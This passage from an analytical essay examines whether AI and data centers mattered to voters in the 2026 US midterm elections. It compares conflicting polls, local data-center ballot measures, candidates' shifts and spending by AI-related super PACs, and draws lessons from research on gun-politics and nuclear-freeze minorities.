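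One test would compare changes in trust in Reagan on arms control with changes on issues where he had not altered his position. If reassurance worked, trust in him should have risen most on arms control. If the economic recovery was responsible, it should have risen by similar amounts on most issues. Interviews with the same people before and after the January speech would be a better test, because they could show whether those who worried most about nuclear war became more willing to vote for him.

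Another comparison is between members of Congress who opposed the freeze but voted for a substitute and those who opposed it and supported no alternative. If voting for a substitute protected members, the second group should have lost more votes in districts where freeze referendums had done well, after allowing for unemployment, party and the strength of the challenger. For Reagan, Wirthlin's two reports in the Reagan Library cover polling before and after the January speech. If Wirthlin asked comparable questions about war in both polls, the reports could show whether the voters Reagan's strategists feared losing had begun to return to him.

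## What the 2026 midterm elections showed about AI as a voting issue

In the November 2026 midterm elections, the debate about AI was mostly about data centers. Voters restricted them in nearly every place that held a local vote on them, Democrats ran advertisements tying Republicans to them, and some governors who had courted the industry turned against it before election day. But few voters named AI or data centers as their top issue, and Democrats made such large gains nationally that the issue's effect is hard to measure. Most of the opposition concerned electricity bills, water and land, and little of it concerned catastrophic harm from AI.

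### Why one poll found 56% and another 1%

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress (Lundry, 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*). But a week after the election, Brent Buchanan, who founded the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said at a *Newsweek* webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

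NBC used a factor-rating question, and voters rated other issues higher than AI and data centers. Government corruption was rated crucial or major by 90% of voters, the cost of living by 89%, the war in Iran by 74%, immigration enforcement by 73%, and AI and data centers by 56%. These figures add up to 382%, so the average voter called nearly four of the five issues crucial or major.

Buchanan's phrase "bottom option" suggests that Cygnal's respondents chose from a list. If they could choose only one issue, a voter who was angry about data centers but angrier about grocery prices would count towards NBC's 56% but not Cygnal's 1%.

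Other surveys fall between these two. The AP Voter Poll covered midterm voters in all 50 states. TrueDot.ai surveyed 1,952 registered voters just before the election, in a poll that OpenAI paid for. The table orders the results by how much respondents had to choose between issues, from least to most. Lundry reports all the results except Cygnal's.

| What voters were asked | Poll | AI or data centers | Other issues |
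|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it was a crucial or major factor | NBC | 56% | Corruption 90%, cost of living 89% |
| Whether it was crucial | AP | About 25% | Corruption and cost of living well above |
| What Washington should prioritise in 2027 | TrueDot | 10% | Economy 38%, grocery costs 27% |
| The most important issue in their vote | TrueDot | 3% | 14th of 15 issues |
| What drove their vote | Cygnal | 1% | Last on the list |

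TrueDot also ran an experiment that helps explain the high figures. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some", almost the same as NBC's 56%. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only the people who said yes how much. Of everyone in that half, 33% said that data centers had influenced them.

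With nearly 1,000 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 or 5 points, so the wording must account for most of the 24-point gap. Asking how much something mattered implies that it did, and many people go along with this. The lower figure may be too low, since some people may say no to avoid a follow-up question. But a similar opening question would probably have lowered NBC's result too.

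OpenAI needs data centers, so it had reason to welcome a low number. But it could not have influenced the October NBC poll, in which 3% also named AI data centers as the most important issue. A Republican firm, an industry-sponsored poll and a television network all found low numbers, so it is safe to say that few voters put the issue first.

It is less clear what the 56% of voters in NBC's result were thinking of. Lundry describes the item as "AI and data centers", while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters. If voters saw the second phrase, the result covers only the buildings and is almost no evidence of their views on chatbots, jobs or safety. The two reports should not count as independent confirmation, because American television networks have usually shared an exit poll and both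 reports may describe the same interviews.

None of these questions shows that anyone changed sides, since many voters who disliked data centers were Democrats already.

### The local votes on data centers

Voters in ten states decided local measures about data centers on November 3. The side that wanted to limit development won 40 of the 41 measures that Ballotpedia counted (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have allowed or endorsed them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of the 430 people who voted rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects.

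Other counts from the days after the election differ slightly, but in each of them opponents of data centers won nearly every contest. Reason, a libertarian magazine, wrote on November 4 that they had won all but two of the 41 contests. Lundry, who built a tracker for election night, counted 46 wins out of 47. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the tracker's website, covers any measure whose question is about data centers, including bans, zoning referendums, deals with developers and advisory votes. Much of the gap between 41 and 47 seems to come from Maine, where Lundry lists seven moratoriums and Ballotpedia lists three.

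Most of the measures were decided by wide margins. Across all 47, the side favouring restrictions took 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. In February, the city council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centers, and residents gathered enough signatures to force a vote. The developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer, but about 80% of voters still voted to overturn all four rezonings.

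Like the nuclear freeze referendums of 1982, these votes show how widely voters support a position, but not how highly they prioritize it. In CBS's exit poll, 62% of Republican voters opposed a data center in their community, but CBS News reports that Republicans voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily told the *Newsweek* webinar that in places that restricted data centers, Democrats and Republicans voted similarly on the measures.

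The data center measures had more practical force than the freeze referendums, none of which could impose a freeze. Of the 41 data center measures Ballotpedia counted, only nine were non-binding. Five banned all data centers, and another twelve banned some, typically the largest. A town that bans data centers may lose tax revenue and construction jobs. Its voters accepted that risk, though they didn't have to weigh the issue against health care or inflation.

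But the data center votes reached far fewer people than the freeze measures, which 30% of American voters could vote on. 260,000 votes would be less than 0.3% of the total in a typical recent midterm, when more than 100 million people vote. The places that voted were also unusual, since many had a project nearby and residents organised enough to fight it. That seems to have made little difference to the level of opposition, because 76% of voters in the national exit poll also opposed a data center in their community.

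Voters objected most when the question was specifically about data centers near them. Lundry found that the restrictive side averaged 76% in measures that used the words "data center" and 64% in those that did not. It averaged 81% on advisory questions about whether people wanted data centers in their area, but 51% on general rules for development, such as adopting township zoning. A Stockton University poll in New Jersey found the same pattern, with voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, while 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed one in their own town.

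This makes the local results a poor guide to opinion on AI as a technology. Most opponents evidently cared a good deal about how close a data center was, but someone who feared what AI might do to humanity would have as much reason to object to one three states away as to one next door.

### How candidates positioned themselves

Democrats who campaigned against data centers won several of the most prominent races. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia ran on platforms that included hard-line positions on data centers. All three states have attracted many of these centers.

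In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms called for a statewide moratorium on building data centers. In Ohio, Amy Acton attacked the industry as one part of a broader campaign, according to Heatmap News' *If This Was a Data Center Election, Data Centers Lost* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt new approvals and took the message to rural Republican areas. *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics* (Levy, 2026) describes an advertisement in which she accused Governor Greg Abbott of "selling you out" to data center companies. She was appealing to people worried about ranchland and dwindling water supplies.

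Ohio's Senate race had some of the most direct attacks over data centers. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and beat him by about five points. In August, a memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had reportedly described data centers as an anchor around Husted's neck. As recently as April, only 5% of senior Republican congressional staffers had expected AI or data centers to be among the three issues that mattered most to voters.

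Abbott and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both recruited data centers but changed course in the summer of 2026. Abbott ordered regulators to make sure that data centers weren't raising Texans' electricity bills, and to hold up projects until they had finished that work. He also promised to seek new regulations and to end a state tax break worth more than a billion dollars a year.

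Shapiro announced on August 18 that Pennsylvania would stop giving data center projects priority for construction permits or a valuable tax exemption unless developers planned to pay the full cost of their electricity, limit their water use and consult the community. He was under pressure from his Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, so both parties were using the issue.

Both governors offered something less than a halt, much as Reagan had offered arms reductions instead of a freeze. Shapiro, a Democrat, won and Abbott, a Republican, lost, but the two results can't show whether the tactic works because it was an excellent year for Democrats. According to Bonatesta, Republicans also lost their majority in the Texas House.

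The shifts are better evidence of electoral leverage than the election results. Two governors who had wanted data centers made them harder to build, within months of an election and while challengers were attacking them over the issue. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in several states, said in the webinar that he saw the changes as signs of mounting public resistance, though he had not seen either governor's private polling. The governors may have had other reasons. Shapiro complained that speculative proposals were swamping the state, which would be a problem even without an election.

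### Whether advertising about data centers helped Democrats

Campaigns and outside groups spent $311 million on advertisements that mentioned AI data centers, in 137 races across 42 states. Democrats accounted for $234 million of this and Republicans for $71 million. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) takes these figures from a memo by the advocacy group Climate Power, which cites the tracking firm AdImpact. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) also puts spending on such television advertisements in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

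The total includes advertisements in which data centers were only one of several subjects. Some Democrats presented a vote for tax cuts as a favour to data center developers, and others pointed to an opponent's shares in technology companies. In Minnesota's First Congressional District, a billboard for the Democratic candidate read "We need lower prices, not data centers". These messages combined data centers with taxes, corruption or the cost of living, so even if one succeeded, it would be unclear which part had persuaded people.

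Reason notes that, before election day, campaign operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* that attacks on data centers were doing poorly with voters, and that some candidates had begun to talk about other things. In a November 4 post, Dave Vorland compared advertising data with the election results and found that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not.

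This finding may be misleading because campaigns chose where to run the advertisements. A Democrat in a conservative area might attack data centers because doing so is one of the few Democratic messages that Republicans like, as Hinojosa did in rural Texas. She would then get a smaller share of the vote than a Democrat in a liberal suburb who never mentioned them, even if the advertisements had helped her. Vorland also published the comparison the day after the election, when states were still counting votes. A fairer comparison would measure each candidate against the party's earlier results in the same district and account for both sides' spending there.

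Reason's suggested explanation is that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers. The $71 million in Republican advertising and Garrity's campaign against Shapiro make this plausible.

Convergence can explain why the advertisements might have had no effect, but not why the candidates who ran them did worse. Either those candidates had harder races to begin with, or the advertisements took money and airtime from a better message. The second is plausible because many more voters put the cost of living first than AI.

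Voters in the most competitive districts may also have seen a clear difference between the parties. In a post-election Hart Research survey cited in Climate Power's memo, voters in battleground districts preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI data centers by 21 points. Climate Power said neither party had an advantage in August. These voters also agreed, by 56% to 20%, that Trump and the Republicans put data centers ahead of the American people.

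Climate Power wants Democrats to keep pressing the issue, so it had reason to publicise a result like this. If the 21-point lead is accurate, though, convergence was far from complete. Individual Republicans could turn against data centers, but Trump kept promoting them, and *Reason* suggests he was perhaps the only national politician still praising them. Many voters may have judged a local Republican by the president's position rather than the candidate's own.

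### Separating AI from the national swing

Democrats would have won the midterms without data centers, because their gains were too widespread to be explained by local disputes over land and water. Within three days of the vote, they had secured 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, which Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, calls the party's biggest congressional landslide in half a century. Bonatesta reports that by November 5 they had also gained a net 262 state legislative seats, while Republicans had not made a net gain in any chamber.

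Broader complaints can influence how people vote. CBS News (2026) found that most voters described inflation as a hardship and that voters who thought the economy was bad favoured Democrats. According to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), most voters in the AP Voter Poll seemed exhausted and exasperated by Trump. Edwards-Levy (2026), in *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, describes the people who elected Democrats as united against Trump but split over which issues mattered most.

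Democrats were winning Republican-held House seats across the country, and that swing makes almost any Democratic message look effective. Heatmap News, which covers energy and climate, noted on election night that congressional races with many attacks on data centers were going heavily to Democrats, and argued that the industry would struggle to deny any role in the outcome. Its examples included Paige Cognetti and Bob Brooks, who focused on data centers and won Republican-held seats in Pennsylvania. Two days later it published *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026), which concluded that data center concerns "probably didn't actually flip many votes".

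Under the invented assumptions used earlier for a single-issue vote, an issue that decides the choice of 3% of voters moves the margin by about 1.1 points. For data centers alone to account for Brown's five-point win in Ohio's Senate race, about 14% of the state's voters would have had to choose on that issue. That is far more than the 1% to 3% who put it first in national polls, but less than the 23% who called it crucial. The issue probably mattered more in Ohio than in most states, because Ohio had 21 of the 47 local measures and a Senate campaign about data centers. Data centers could have decided the race, but a smaller effect is more likely.

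Researchers could do better by comparing places that were similar except for data centers. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) describes an analysis by Humans First, which found that Republican counties with data center projects moved away from the party. But many Republican counties would have done so in 2026 for reasons unrelated to data centers. If, for example, counties with projects swung nine points towards Democrats and otherwise similar counties swung eight, data centers could account for about one point of the nine.

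Finding similar counties is the difficult part, because developers look for land, power lines and fast internet connections, often within reach of a growing city. The counties they choose may have more commuters, more newcomers and faster-rising house prices than other Republican areas, and any of these could have made voters there more likely to leave the party in 2026.

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article in The Conversation by four survey researchers connected with the University of Massachusetts, suggests that Republicans' ties to an unpopular AI industry may have hurt them. Its evidence includes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed a data center in their community. Opposition was 76% among Democrats, 67% among independents and 52% among Republicans.

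The survey shows broad opposition to data centers, but it took place more than two months before the election and doesn't show that anyone voted because of the issue. CBS News adds that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats. That would be true even if the issue had changed no votes, because Democrats were more likely than Republicans to oppose a local data center (87% compared with 62%).

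The most interesting voters are those who switched parties. *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026), a Navigator Research survey of 3,000 midterm voters, estimates that about 6% voted for Trump in 2024 and for Democrats in 2026. Because each switch counts twice, they account for about 12 points of margin, before subtracting voters who switched the other way. Of these switchers to Democrats, 69% wanted wider access to health care and an end to price gouging on prescription drugs, and 60% agreed that the right way to lower costs was to end tariffs and the Iran war and stop corporate price gouging. These are opinions rather than reasons for switching, but the switchers had plenty of motives unrelated to AI.

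### How much of this was about AI risk

Most people who opposed data centers gave practical reasons. When TrueDot asked about their worries, higher electricity bills came first at 23%, followed by harm from AI and strain on the power grid at 15% each, and water use at 13%. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electricity bill. When the Massachusetts researchers had opponents explain their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life.

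Lundry therefore calls 2026 an affordability election rather than an AI election. Residents who can't vote against grocery prices can vote against a large campus next to their subdivision, especially if they expect it to raise their bills. Climate Power, on the other side of politics, takes much the same view in its memo, which blames the backlash on rising utility bills.

TrueDot's closest measure of concern about AI risk among opponents of data centers was the 15% who named harm from AI, but "harm" could mean lost jobs, fraud or surveillance. If the same share applied to the 3% of voters who made data centers their top issue, fewer than one voter in 200 would have put data centers first because of any kind of harm from AI. This is only a rough estimate, because the two groups may have had different worries.

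People's objections to data centers may have gone beyond practical complaints. Buchanan said that participants in his focus groups called them "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the centers would expand surveillance. Mamo heard voters say that the world was moving too fast and slipping out of their control. Persily argued that wider anxieties about AI shaped how people saw the buildings, though he thought it wrong to dismiss their objections about bills and water as irrational. Similarly, TrueDot found that 28% of respondents said politicians' failure to listen had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the facilities themselves.

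Concern about AI as a technology was widespread, but voters gave the war in Iran more weight. Midterm voters told Navigator Research, by a 48-point margin, that the country needed more regulation to protect people from AI's "risks and threats". That was twice the 24-point margin by which they took the progressive side on the war. But in NBC's exit poll, 74% called the war a crucial or major factor in their vote, compared with 56% for AI and data centers.

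In Buchanan's own survey, only 1% said that AI drove their vote, but when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, people put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. New members of Congress could take this as permission to regulate AI, but they have less reason to fear losing votes if they don't, because apparently so few voters would choose a candidate over the issue.

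Politicians also responded to these complaints. Climate Power counts at least 14 sitting Democratic governors who have acted or proposed rules to make data centers use clean energy and pay their own costs, and nine newly elected ones who have promised similar steps. The group wants the new Democratic majority in Congress to make technology companies pay for the power they need, build clean energy and give communities a say. None of these measures would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

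Moratoriums are more closely connected to AI risk, because developers of advanced AI need enormous amounts of computing power. If enough states stopped construction, progress might slow. But a ban in one town or state mostly encourages companies to build elsewhere, and it does not require safety testing or security measures. Mamo, who had advised Democrats, did not want a national ban, because some parts of the country want economic development.

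Catastrophic risk did come up at the webinar, a week after the election. Persily, a law professor, said that existing liability law could deal with some specific harms from AI but not with its existential risk, and he suggested testing before release and incident reporting as further safeguards. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, called for a federal agency to evaluate AI systems before companies deploy them.

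How much a candidate could gain by warning about catastrophe remains unclear. NBC's question didn't separate catastrophic risk from other reasons for caring about AI or data centers, and AdImpact's $311 million covers advertisements that mentioned data centers. Brown, Acton, Bottoms and Hinojosa attacked data centers and the companies behind them, so their victories can't be credited to fear of extinction or loss of control. So many Democrats won in 2026, whatever they said about AI, that even a win by a candidate who campaigned mainly on catastrophic risk would have shown that the issue helped only if the candidate had outperformed other Democrats in similar districts.

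## How organised minorities and campaign money make politicians fear an issue

An issue that few voters rank first can still frighten politicians if those few vote on it, give money and watch how members of Congress vote. *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) reports that in Gallup surveys from 2017, less than 2% of Americans called gun control the country's most important problem and less than 0.5% named abortion. Yet few members of Congress would treat either issue as politically harmless. The 1% figure for computers and technology in Gallup's 2026 polling therefore doesn't prove that politicians can safely ignore AI.

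After a gunman killed twenty children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, polls found that 90% of Americans favoured wider background checks on gun buyers. The Senate rejected them four months later. President Barack Obama attributed the defeat to opponents who "stay focused on this one issue during election time".

### How senators' votes change as re-election nears

Bouton and colleagues tested this explanation on US senators. In their model, senators weigh their own views against their desire for re-election, which matters more as the election approaches. The researchers therefore expected a senator who disagrees with an intense minority to vote with his own views early in his term and with the minority near the end. They expected no such change from senators who already agree with the minority, are retiring or hold safe seats.

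Senators serve six-year terms, and a third of them face election every two years, so every roll call includes some who will soon face voters and others who won't for years. The researchers compared senators in the last two years of their terms with the rest, then compared each senator's votes at different times. They took the relevant votes from interest groups' lists and used party as a rough guide to each senator's own views.

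| Issue | Votes studied | Who changed near re-election | Comparing different senators | Comparing the same senator over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 15, from 1994 to 2012 | Democrats, towards gun owners | 7.0 to 8.5 points | About 10 points |
| Environment | 397, from 1971 to 2012 | Republicans, towards regulation | 1.7 to 2.2 points | 1.3 to 1.4 points |
| Reproductive rights | 51, from 1997 to 2012 | Neither party | No clear change | No clear change |

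Abortion has committed voters on both sides, so a senator who switched would anger one group to please the other. On guns, the committed voters were mostly on one side. Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, cast 11 of the gun votes. He sided with gun owners once, in 2008, on the only one of the 11 held in the last two years of a term.

If Democrats held 50 Senate seats, about 17 of their senators would be in the last two years of their terms, and a shift of 7 to 10 points among those senators would change between one and two votes on a typical gun bill. Gun owners' full influence could be larger, because the method does not count senators who fear them enough to vote with them throughout their terms.

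Democrats who were retiring, or who had won their last election by more than about 42 points, showed no shift towards gun owners. These results fit the theory, but only 14 senators in the gun sample were retiring and only 14 held safe seats. Republicans also moved about 3 points towards gun owners near re-election, although chance could explain that. The environmental result is based on far more votes, but the effect is small.

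Senators changed their votes only in states where the minority was neither very small nor very large. They could ignore a tiny group, while a very large one could keep them voting its way for the whole term.

Bouton and colleagues think senators feared losing votes more than money, because lobbying on gun regulation was only about 2% of lobbying on finance or health. This is reasonable, but senators also need money most when an election is near, so the timing alone doesn't show which they feared losing more.

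### Why a smaller group outweighed a larger one

In 16 surveys between 1959 and 1977, about three-quarters of Americans supported requiring a police permit to buy a gun (Smith 1980, *The 75% Solution*). Supporters of permits reported slightly stronger feelings than opponents in a national survey (Schuman and Presser 1981, *The Attitude-Action Connection and the Issue of Gun Control*). This finding did not support a popular explanation for the lack of legislation, which was that opponents felt more strongly.

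*The Gun Control Paradox*, by Schuman and Presser, describes a 2011 survey in which 57% favoured requiring gun permits and 43% opposed it. Supporters said they felt more strongly, but opponents were more likely to say that a candidate's position on permits affected their vote for Congress. Among opponents, 13% had both given money to an organisation concerned with the issue and written to a public official about it, compared with 3% of supporters. These activist opponents made up about 5.6% of everyone surveyed and activist supporters about 1.7%, so a legislator would have heard from more than three times as many activists against permits as for them, even though the majority favoured permits.

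Organisation probably explains some of this. Among opponents who had both written and given money, 34% belonged to the National Rifle Association (NRA), compared with 4% of other opponents. Membership may have made people more active, or active people may have been more likely to join.

The gap can change over time. The political scientist John Sides noted that it was larger in 2011 than in 1978. More recently, according to *Why do issues whose time has come stick around*, supporters of gun regulation have become more active and stayed active, whereas their energy used to fade after each shooting.

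Supporters of the nuclear freeze had the same weakness, since few of them wrote to Congress or gave money.

### Antinuclear groups in elections

Antinuclear organisers tried to increase the influence of the minority who would act on the issue. The physicist Leo Szilard founded the Council for a Livable World in 1962 to steer donations to Senate candidates who favoured arms control. It focused particularly on small states, where campaigns are cheap and the winner's vote in the Senate counts as much as any other. One of its first candidates, George McGovern, won in South Dakota that year by 597 votes. The margin was small enough that the council's donors could have decided the race, but so could many other factors.

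The council added a committee for House races, PeacePAC, in 1982, and freeze campaigners later formed Freeze Voter '84 to supply money and volunteers to candidates who backed the freeze. Such groups' victories are hard to interpret. John Rousselot, the California Republican whom a pro-freeze group targeted over his 1982 vote, lost his seat that November, but he was also running during a recession in a new district that favoured Democrats.

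Few voters in 1984 connected the arms race with their local House candidates. But a group of a few thousand committed people in one district would barely show up in a national survey, so some House members could still have had reason to worry.

### Who paid for the AI campaigns of 2026

Wealthy people and companies in the AI industry paid for much of the campaigning on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. They spent this money mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them.

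Leading the Future opened in August 2025. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. The network supports light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state rules. Its Democratic arm is called Think Big and its Republican arm American Mission. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) places it among the groups modelled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that punished the industry's critics in 2024 and rewarded its friends in both parties.

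Public First began months later to counter Leading the Future. It wants binding safety rules for companies building the most advanced models, and it also supports candidates from both parties. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) describes a nonprofit, Public First Action, with ties to three super PACs. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $40 million, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. Even so, a gift that covers salaries or research can free other donors' money for campaigns.

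Guardrails Alliance draws on AI workers and two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Its stated goal is to make the AI industry's money "politically toxic", so it mostly attacks candidates the industry supports. By mid-October it had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and an associated nonprofit, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

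Tomorrow Together also focuses on defeating opponents of regulation. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead it. Gage classes both it and Guardrails Alliance as "AI Populists", who care more about who controls AI than about the technology itself, and lists Democratic donors among their funders. A win by either group would therefore not be clear evidence that voters fear catastrophe.

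### How much the two sides spent

Groups that favoured regulation appear to have outspent the industry's side on direct campaigning, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million as of November 6, according to Gage. The figures come from a tracker that collects Federal Election Commission filings every six hours (Transformer, *About This Tracker*).

Public First alone says it spent more than $63 million, which is compatible with Gage's total of $44.4 million if the two figures measure different things. Gage's total covers independent expenditures, meaning spending that openly urges people to elect or defeat a candidate. It doesn't include what a nonprofit spends on staff, polling and issue advertisements that don't tell anyone how to vote. At least $18.6 million of Public First's spending must fall outside Gage's total, and probably much more, because that total also includes spending by Guardrails Alliance,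 Tomorrow Together and others. Late paperwork is unlikely to explain much of the gap, since groups must report large independent expenditures within a day or two.

Other totals differ for similar reasons. Curi's mid-October figure of $48 million includes individual donors as well as safety groups. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a separate tracker's total of $79 million for AI super PACs on all sides, across 68 House and Senate seats.

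The gap in the industry's figures is larger. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future had raised more than $140 million by October. Yet the group finished with just over $20 million after modest direct spending. Pledges, running costs and issue advertising could account for much of the rest. Brockman, for example, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

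### The Alex Bores primary

The two networks fought their most expensive contest in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that makes AI developers report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. An early advertisement against him argued that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

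According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks, which was over 40% of everything they spent on primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is little evidence of whether voters wanted regulation. Bores lost despite a large advantage in money. Both networks may have overestimated how many people would vote based on AI. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, cited by Fortune (2026), AI had gained more in importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

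If Leading the Future meant to scare other candidates away from regulation, it failed, at least in the short term. The day after the vote, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that candidates who wanted AI safety rules were "far from silenced". But any who were considering writing a state AI law had seen that doing so could hurt them politically.

### What the win records prove

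All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost in November, and so did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so the two groups targeted ten candidates in total. Nine of them were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere.

If each of the nine Republicans had an 85% chance of losing without any advertising about AI, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 23% of the time. A national swing pushes every race in the same direction, so the real chance of all nine losing would have been higher. Groups can also choose incumbents who already look weak.

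The networks that supported both parties are a better test, because the Democrats and Republicans they supported had similar backing. The table shows the more closely watched general-election results that Gage lists for each network.

| Network | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz won | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout lost |
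| Public First | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener won | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer lost; Pete Ricketts won |

A candidate's party predicts nearly all of these results, while the backing network's position on AI predicts very few. In Florida's 25th District, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First, the reverse of the two networks' results in most other places.

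The swing against Republicans cannot explain the loss of Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, the one Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance helped to defeat, because his opponent, Angela Gonzales-Torres, was a democratic socialist. The industry's support may have hurt him, as Guardrails Alliance intended. But voters who wanted a more left-wing representative had another reason to choose her, and one race is not enough to separate the two effects.

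Leading the Future's early victories prove just as little. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* notes that two Texas Republicans the network supported in March won their primaries without a run-off, so their races were never close. In the general election, the network put most of its money into safe seats. Its largest spending in a competitive race was for Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Estimates of that spending range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million.

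Fairshake's record shows how much a group's choice of races can inflate its success rate. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Its spokesman advertised a success rate of about 92%, although roughly half of its money had gone to candidates who lost.

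### Fear of donors and fear of voters

Donors can make a politician fear an issue that hardly any voters care about, because their advertisements don't have to mention it. A super PAC that dislikes a candidate's position on AI can attack her over taxes or immigration, and can promote candidates it favours the same way. In Texas, an American Mission advertisement presented Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior" and made no explicit reference to AI (Texas Tribune, 2026).

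This kind of fear depends heavily on reputation. In 2024 Fairshake claimed credit for Sherrod Brown's defeat in Ohio's Senate race, and the chief executive of Coinbase, one of its backers, said that opposing crypto was a good way to end a political career. In 2026 the crypto industry spent more than $64 million trying to keep Brown out of the Senate, but he won. White (2026) argues in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that lawmakers now have much less reason to be afraid. They may still want to avoid such spending, since few of them could expect a national swing as favourable as Brown's.

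Donations from supporters of AI regulation can make politicians less afraid of donors who oppose it, even if no voter changes their mind. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving because he worried that a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" would silence candidates. Other donors gave similar motives. If they succeed, politicians who already want to regulate AI can do so at less political risk, but those who don't would have little to fear unless the same donors also attack them.

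Guardrails Alliance does attack them, relying on voters' dislike of the industry. Its executive director, Shaunna Thomas, told Curi that the test was whether candidates who took AI money and opposed regulation would lose, and whether people would clearly see this as a central cause. A defeat may scare politicians even if they draw the wrong conclusion from it. Several of the group's targets lost, but other members can easily attribute those losses to the size of the Democratic victory.

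The industry's behaviour suggests that its money had become a burden in close races. In late October, Sledge found that 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. A group that expected its help to be welcome would normally spend more on such races. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. However, Leading the Future may have been saving money, and it says it is preparing for 2028.

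### Whether AI risk has committed voters

AI risk has committed donors, including researchers at AI companies and safety organisations, and people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. They are wealthy enough to affect a primary, but they are few and live mostly in a handful of cities, so most members of Congress would never meet one as a constituent.

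None of the four networks has shown that it can deliver a bloc of votes. The NRA, by comparison, had about 4 million members in 2012, or roughly 9,000 per House district on average, and many of them voted on guns alone. Unions back Guardrails Alliance, but teachers and professors join those unions mainly over pay and working conditions, so it would be a mistake to count them as AI risk voters.

Residents who fought data centers come closest to a committed minority, but most of them were protecting their bills, water or land.

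Some voters may already choose candidates because they fear catastrophe from AI. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside certain local contests, but a group of 1% or less could easily go unnoticed in national results. Pollsters would be more likely to find such a group with Schuman and Presser's questions. They could ask people who fear catastrophic harm from AI whether a candidate's position on the issue affects their vote, and whether they have written to an official or given money because of it. They would also have to ask people who oppose regulation, because an active group on that side could cancel out the pressure, as the two sides do on abortion.

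## What would have to change for AI risk to cost politicians votes

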